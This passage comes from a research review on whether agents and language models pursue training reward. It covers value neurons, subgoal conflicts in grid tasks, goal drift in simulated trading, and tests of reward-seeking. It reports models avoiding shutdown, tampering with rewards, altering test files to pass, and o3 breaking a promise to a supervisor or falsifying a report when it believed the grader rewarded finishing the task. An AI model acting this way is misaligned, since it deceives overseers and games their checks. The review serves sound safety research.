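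To test whether the model needs the value neurons, they set the top 1 percent in a single layer to zero. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2 percent to between 1.2 and 37.0 percent, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons hardly changed this accuracy. Zeroing the value neurons left accuracy on two tests of factual recall roughly the same, so the edit didn't break the model entirely.

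This shows that the neurons matter for reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model uses them as a value signal, because a model could get almost everything wrong for many reasons. A more specific test would raise the signal while the model follows a mistaken line of reasoning. If the model uses the signal to decide whether to continue, it should abandon the mistake less often. Xu and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and note that the neurons they chose may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity. Even if the signal is real, a model could predict whether it will succeed without choosing its words in order to succeed.

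*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which the language model Llama 3 70B played a simple text game. In each of 30 rounds, the model chose left or right twice and then received a reward. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the surprise term in Q-learning, which is the difference between the reward an agent expects and the reward it gets.

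Switching this feature off made the model play worse and less like a Q-learner, while switching off the feature least related to surprise did not make it play less like one. When the researchers set the feature to a negative number, later layers also contained less information about the value of each action. These results are better evidence than a fall in accuracy alone, because the researchers predicted what kind of change they would see. They could have gone further by raising the feature after the model chose left and checking whether it then chose left more often.

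The reward in this experiment was a number in the prompt, so Llama received its past rewards as input, like the recurrent network that pulls levers. Llama was trained to predict the next word, and the game's points never changed its parameters. Demircan and colleagues provide good evidence that a network can track a reward, but that reward was not the one Llama was trained on.

Luo and colleagues come closest to showing that an edit to value redirects a model's choices as predicted. They also tested models on a simulated shopping site, where they defined value as the average score of 40 continuations that the model generated after clicking on a product. A program that read the values and applied the learned edit raised the largest model's score from 0.358 to 0.452. Without this intervention, the model often failed to act on the value information. The improvement therefore shows that this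 information can influence the model's choices when a researcher intervenes, but not that it normally does.

### An internal test of an override

A test of an override would apply these methods to an agent whose subgoal conflicts with its target. Suppose an agent was trained on the small grid with the target in many different places, so that it had reason to track the target's location. It also received 5 points for visiting whichever square the subgoal signal indicated. The target is now in column 9 of row 4, and the subgoal is the northern square, in column 5 of row 7.

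The researcher should look for the choice in column 5, because until then the agent can walk east along the row whichever goal it is heading for. In column 5, a step north leads to the subgoal and a step east passes it. With γ at 0.95, going straight on from there returns about 25.7 points and the detour about 23.4, so an agent that computes with reward will go east, as will an agent acting from habit.

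The researcher then makes three separate edits at this square, each in a fresh copy of the run:

- **The target.** The edit changes the target's represented location to column 5, row 1, which is directly south. An agent that is heading for the target should step south, while one that is repeating a practiced walk should continue east.
- **The subgoal.** The edit moves the subgoal's represented location to the square just north of the agent. The detour now costs only two extra steps and returns about 28.2 points, so an agent that had rejected the subgoal because it was too far away should step north. If the agent continues east, it may not have been using the subgoal signal.
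- **The value signal.** The edit lowers the predicted return for going east and leaves the target and subgoal alone. If the agent compares predicted returns, lowering this one by 2 points shouldn't change its choice, but lowering it by 3 should, because the two routes differ by about 2.3.

The edit to the target may also change the value signal, since the network could compute one from the other. The researcher can control for this by moving the represented target while holding the value signal at its original level. If the agent still turns south, information about the target can affect its moves without passing through that signal.

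The value signal must also affect the agent's moves, so the output of a separate critic isn't enough. Even a signal that does this might reflect the target but not the score, just as the activity in the Sokoban network doesn't reflect the cost of each step. To find out, the researcher would need to change the score, give the agent information about the change, and check whether the signal changes too.

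As with the behavioral tests, the researcher should first try all three edits in trials without a conflict. It is safer to copy activity from a run in which the target really was in the south, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese, than to add an arbitrary amount, which may push the network into a state it never normally reaches.

None of the studies described here makes all three edits during a conflict over an assigned subgoal, and it isn't clear that anyone has. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that internal studies of sequential decisions have so far used toy environments or static settings, but a toy environment would be enough for this test.

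The cheese experiment is again the nearest. At the decision squares of 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues separately altered the activity associated with the cheese and with the corner. Subtracting the cheese activity made the agent less likely to go toward the cheese, and adding the corner activity made it more likely to go toward the corner. Making both edits together produced both effects. Adding cheese activity or subtracting corner activity had almost no effect, so a researcher who had tried only those two edits might have concluded that neither destination affected the agent's choice. Both destinations came from the agent's training, so neither was an assigned subgoal, and the researchers did not alter a value signal.

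## Conflicting goals in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually gets its final goal from its prompt. Suppose a language model were walking the small grid, and its prompt told it to reach the target in column 9 and visit the northern square on the way. If it walked straight to the target, an observer could again say that it had overridden the subgoal. But the model's training reward came from graders that scored its work on many other tasks, such as coding problems and conversations, and never from reaching that target.

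The override could therefore be instruction following. Training may have taught the model to do what prompts ask, and the model may have treated the instruction about the target as the more important of the two. It may instead have predicted that a grader would check only whether it reached the target. Or it may have continued a pattern in its context, the text available to it as it works, including its own earlier actions. A tester can edit the prompt, but it is harder to find out what the model learned from a large and mostly undisclosed training history.

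### Rules that compete with the task

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, Potham (2025) asked six language models to reach a green square on a 4-by-4 grid. In half the trials, the prompt also contained a rule labeled as the highest priority, such as never stepping on a red tile. Only some layouts had a route to the square that obeyed the rule.

The model o4 mini followed the red-tile rule in every trial, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed it in none. Gemini crossed red tiles even in layouts where a safe route was only a few steps longer. It may therefore have failed to connect the rule with the map at all, rather than valuing the goal above the rule.

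Another rule forbade picking up a blue key. Llama 4 Scout obeyed it in 95 percent of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 30 percent, but Potham attributes the difference to skill, because Scout generally couldn't pick things up. A lack of skill, which could look like disobedience in Lee's experiments, looked like obedience here. Adding a rule also made the task much harder. In one layout with a simple detour around the red tiles, the models' average success rate fell from 80 to 14 percent when the prompt included the rule to avoid them. An agent may likewise drop a subgoal because it can't plan a route that includes it.

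Researchers disagreed in a similar way in 2025 about models that avoided being shut down before they had finished a task. Some thought the models were pursuing the task, and others thought the models had misread which instruction took priority.

### A key with nothing to open

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. Its moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not simply favoring one direction.

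The researchers then added a key. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. In another set, they removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Of the moves that were not on a shortest route to the goal, 75 percent went toward the key.

The model mostly collected the key when it was useful and left it when it was not, so a simple tendency to approach keys would not explain the fall from 100 to 17 percent. That tendency also seems to have had some influence, however. In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up this key in 67.3 percent of runs, compared with the 50 percent expected if it chose between the routes at random.

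Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt competed with associations from training, such as associating keys with progress in games. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on a keys-and-chests game also gathered useless keys, but in training, keys had let them open chests for reward. GPT-OSS-20B could have learned to associate keys with progress from text about games it never played.

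The prompt could also explain why the model collected the key. It described what keys and doors do, which a reader might reasonably take as a hint that the key matters. A tester could replace the key with an equally conspicuous but useless object, described at the same length. If the model collected this object as often as the key, associations with games would be a poor explanation.

### Maps and plans inside the model

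In the same study, the researchers looked for information about the goal in the model's activity. They trained probes to identify what occupied each square, using activity from just before the model began its written reasoning. A small neural network probe identified around 70 percent of squares correctly, and up to 75.7 percent on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe on those grids. The neural network's predicted goal location was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

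After the written reasoning, the accuracy of this map fell from 75 to 60 percent, while a separate probe's accuracy in predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. The model may have worked out what to do and then kept less of the map in a form that a probe could read.

Arghal and colleagues also used the recovered maps to interpret the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. They conclude that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but a faulty map will make some bad moves look right by chance. The model's moves also generally fit the real grid better than the recovered map.

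They also ran preliminary tests of whether the model used this information, replacing its activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the action. Replacing that much activity is close to showing the model a different grid or giving it a different decision, so the result is much weaker evidence of a represented goal than the maze experiment in which editing a single number redirected the agent.

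The probes recovered maps and plans on grids without keys, so they don't show what happened inside the model when it went to collect a useless key.

### An easier subgoal can win without being worth more

In the household test by Liu and colleagues, a subgoal overrode the final goal, the reverse of the usual case. The model JEV usually favored putting a cold mug on the table over heating it first, until the researchers deleted the placement subgoal.

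Putting down the cold mug does not complete the task, and the agent has to pick it up again before heating it. The agent therefore can't have chosen this action by sensibly comparing what each action contributes to the goal. The placement subgoal differed in that a single action would complete it.

The difficulty seems to come from the order of the steps. JEV completed 70.8 percent of tasks with two subgoals that it could do in either order, such as putting two pencils in a drawer, but only 14.7 percent of tasks in which it had to clean, heat or cool an object before placing it. All five other models Liu and colleagues tested also gave more probability to the required step when the easier subgoal was gone.

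A general hint to consider dependencies between the requirements changed success rates by −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. A worked example about heating a mug before placing it helped some models more. It raised the success rate of one version of Qwen from 41.7 to 58.3 percent, but that of JEV only from 19.0 to 24.1 percent. The example would probably have helped more if the models had merely misread the instructions.

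The same models were better at recognizing the right step afterward. Liu and colleagues asked them to rate how much an action had helped in runs that eventually succeeded. JEV's average rating rose from 0.41 when it saw only the events up to that action to 0.59 when it saw the whole run. In a separate comparison with the whole run visible, JEV rated actions that completed a subgoal at 0.659 and actions that changed nothing at 0.298. Knowing how a run ended could still make every action in it look better, but JEV did not rate every action highly.

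JEV's ratings were good enough to train a much smaller model that completed 86.8 percent of the ordered tasks. JEV could apparently judge a step by its consequences but often failed to anticipate them when choosing a step. The test gives no reason to think JEV made these choices to pursue training reward. JEV's provider has not disclosed how it trained JEV, so an observer could hardly say what that reward was.

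### When a temporary goal outlasts its purpose

A language-model agent can also start with the right goal and gradually depart from it, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, gave the agent a final goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing emissions. The agent then traded stocks over several simulated quarters, and each available stock served only one of the two goals.

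In the first test, the agent received emails and news articles that contained pressure to adopt the other goal, but no direct instruction to do so. The drift score is the drop, under this pressure, in the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its final goal. A drop from 80 to 60 percent gives a score of 0.2. With profit as the final goal and a plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

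When the prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal", the drift nearly disappeared. Much of the drift may therefore have come from the agent's judgment about what its instructions allowed. A fund manager told to make money might reasonably give some weight to what the fund's stakeholders want, unless the instructions rule this out.

The second test is closer to the subgoal experiments. The agent's instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then to minimize emissions, its final goal throughout. Once the fund was large enough, the agent no longer had a reason to hold high-profit, high-emission stocks. This resembles a revaluation test because a familiar activity loses its value and the agent has to change its behavior without further training. The agent had to check the fund's size with a tool, so it could also fail by not noticing that the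 first phase was over.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, although the effect was minimal for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its new investments showed no drift in any of its 240 runs, even after 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones. Sonnet had been among the worst in the first test under the plain prompt, so neither test's result should count as a general measure of how firmly it holds a goal.

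### A goal, or more of the same?

The agents' parameters stayed fixed during these simulations, so a longer profit phase could not strengthen a habit the way practice does on the small grid. Anything that carried over from that phase did so through the context. The agent might have adopted profit as a goal of its own, or it might have continued the kind of trading already in its context.

Arike and colleagues tried to separate these causes by altering the history. They first replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Most drift scores were much lower, so the distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Later drift scores rose as the context contained more of these random replies.

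An agent that continues a series of random strings is not pursuing profit, so a pattern can disrupt an agent without giving it a rival goal. This result is weaker evidence about the original test, where the earlier replies made sense. Models that did badly in one test tended to do badly in the other, but with only four models, most of these correlations were not statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

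In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Under pressure from emails and news, these models all kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, drifted again.

The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason in writing before they act usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Since GPT-4o mini had made the earlier trades, the drift can't have come from a goal the newer models had been pursuing themselves.

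The new model might have reasonably inferred that the fund's policy had changed, rather than just copying the earlier trades, because it received a long record in which the fund invested against its stated goal and outsiders praised the change. A tester could keep the same trades but add a note that a previous manager had made them by mistake. A model that had inferred a policy change should then return to the stated goal, while the note should have less effect on a model that was copying the trades.

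Menon and colleagues also ran three tests and found that the result of one was a poor predictor of the result of another. In the first, the tested model took over from GPT-4o mini 10 quarters after the end of a 32-quarter temporary phase, when GPT-4o mini should already have switched to the final goal. In the second, they rewrote the system prompt partway through a model's own run to specify the opposite goal. In the third, a user message contradicted the system prompt.

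| Model | Consistently returns to the final goal after taking over | Adopts the rewritten goal | Obeys the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | In all runs |
| GPT-5-mini | No | Yes | In all runs |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without reasoning | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | More often than any model except the two GPT-5 models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | Rarely |
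| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | No | Usually | More often than without reasoning |

The second test gives the clearest evidence of continuation. The only goal in the system prompt now called for different trades, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept making the old ones. Qwen3-235B gave considerable weight to the system prompt when a user contradicted it, so a general tendency to disregard system prompts does not fully explain its persistence.

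Some of the drift apparently came simply from unclear instructions about whether to sell stocks already in the portfolio. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-mini followed the final goal imperfectly until the researchers stated explicitly that the whole budget, including those stocks, had to serve that goal. It then followed the goal consistently. In another simulation, where the agent sorted patients in an emergency room, most of the newer models recovered from an inherited history. The researchers suggest that the task's simpler choices may have helped.

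Neither study gave its agents any reward during the simulation. The tests with rewritten prompts and inherited histories suggest that many models would persist with a pattern merely because it was in their context, much as they persist with a temporary goal. An agent that stays with such a goal may therefore look as if it has come to value the goal for its own sake when it has not.

### Tampering with the reward

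None of this bears directly on training reward. The most direct way to pursue reward would be to change whatever assigns it. The best-known figure for this, which Turner cites, is 8 cases in 33,000 trials. It comes from an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a Claude model step by step toward rewriting its own reward function.

Such a low rate is good evidence against a strong, general drive to tamper in that model, but it does not show that reward played no part in the model's choices. A model could care about reward and still leave the reward function alone because it had learned that editing it was forbidden or because it expected to be caught.

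The rate also depends on what training has encouraged. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that often learned to exploit loopholes built into four training games, one of which concerned reward tampering. But exploiting the loopholes earned reward, so training could have strengthened that behavior directly, without giving the models any interest in reward itself.

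### Changing what a model takes its grader to reward

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test that does not involve tampering. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. Changing that belief in a reward-seeking model should therefore change its behavior.

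To change the belief, they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents did not show any AI system acting on these preferences, because a model might simply have imitated that behavior. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved the statement or recognized a test.

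A model taught only that its grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code might infer that users prefer them too and adopt them for the users' sake. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. For one copy, the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. For the other, the preferences are reversed. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 40 percent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that gave both parties equal weight would have a gap of zero.

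The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think this training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning. They may be right, but in that case a change in the gap is more trustworthy than the gap itself.

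They then applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, and it comes from a single training run.

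In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then could not finish its coding task without it. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
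|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times higher when the grader rewarded finishing the task, while the early version's were about twice as high. The difference was similar when the task was to decide whether to falsify a report.

The late version kept or broke the promise depending on its belief about reward. A goal of only finishing the task should have led it to break the promise under both beliefs, and a goal of only being honest should have led it to keep the promise under both. This is much better evidence that information about reward guides a model's choices than any override in a grid experiment, because the researchers changed that information and the choices changed to match.

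It still does not show that the model wants reward. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to get something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might instead want each of its actions reinforced, or want developers to deploy it regardless of its reward. A model might also treat a grader's preferences as its best evidence of what it is supposed to do.

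The result also does not meet Turner's 2025 criteria for a reward optimizer, because the model did not interfere with the reward signal. It comes closer to his 2022 definition, since the late version usually gave up the task when the grader rewarded honesty. However, the late version had also made a promise, and the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets reduced promise-breaking in the early version well below its original rate.

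Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, which the models had learned to pass by altering the test files. After that training, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Neither set of invented documents mentioned altering test files, so learning one way to exploit a grader seems to have made these models more responsive to graders in other respects.

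### What reasoning about reward can mean

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning sometimes comes close to settling why they chose an action. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a late version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

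Most cases are less clear. Suppose a model writes, "To get a high reward, I should finish the program." It may be using "high reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a way of talking about AI systems that it learned from text. If it does mean the training reward, that reward could be its final goal or a means to another goal, such as avoiding further changes to its parameters. In each case, the model would write the same sentence and produce the same finished program.

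A model's reasoning can also contradict the obvious interpretation of its behavior. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that had to choose between a grader's stated preference and the users' preference. It chose the users' preference, which looks like the opposite of reward-seeking, but it reasoned that graders would reward this choice. A test that makes a model choose between reward and the task can fail in this way whenever the model recognizes that it is being tested.

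Longer reasoning often contains several possible motives for an action. In one run of the promise experiment, the late version of o3 recalled that leadership treats broken promises as failures, considered whether it was being tested on that, noted that a grader would run the program, and decided that it wanted to complete the task. *metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* describes such reasoning as compatible with "many mutually exclusive stories" about why a model acted. OpenAI reports that reasoning about grading and oversight became more common during o3's training, including in games. This could mean that the model became more interested in reward or that it got into the habit of discussing it.

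A model can also act on information about its grader without mentioning the grader. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so at least 7 percent of runs included such an action without a written mention of a grader. Counting mentions would miss these runs and wrongly include runs in which the model considered the grader and then ignored it.

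Internal measurements may eventually provide better evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has distinct internal activity for environments that are easier or harder to exploit. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. The change in behavior is evidence that the model was using that representation. The lower reward is weaker evidence, because almost any damage to a network can lower its score.
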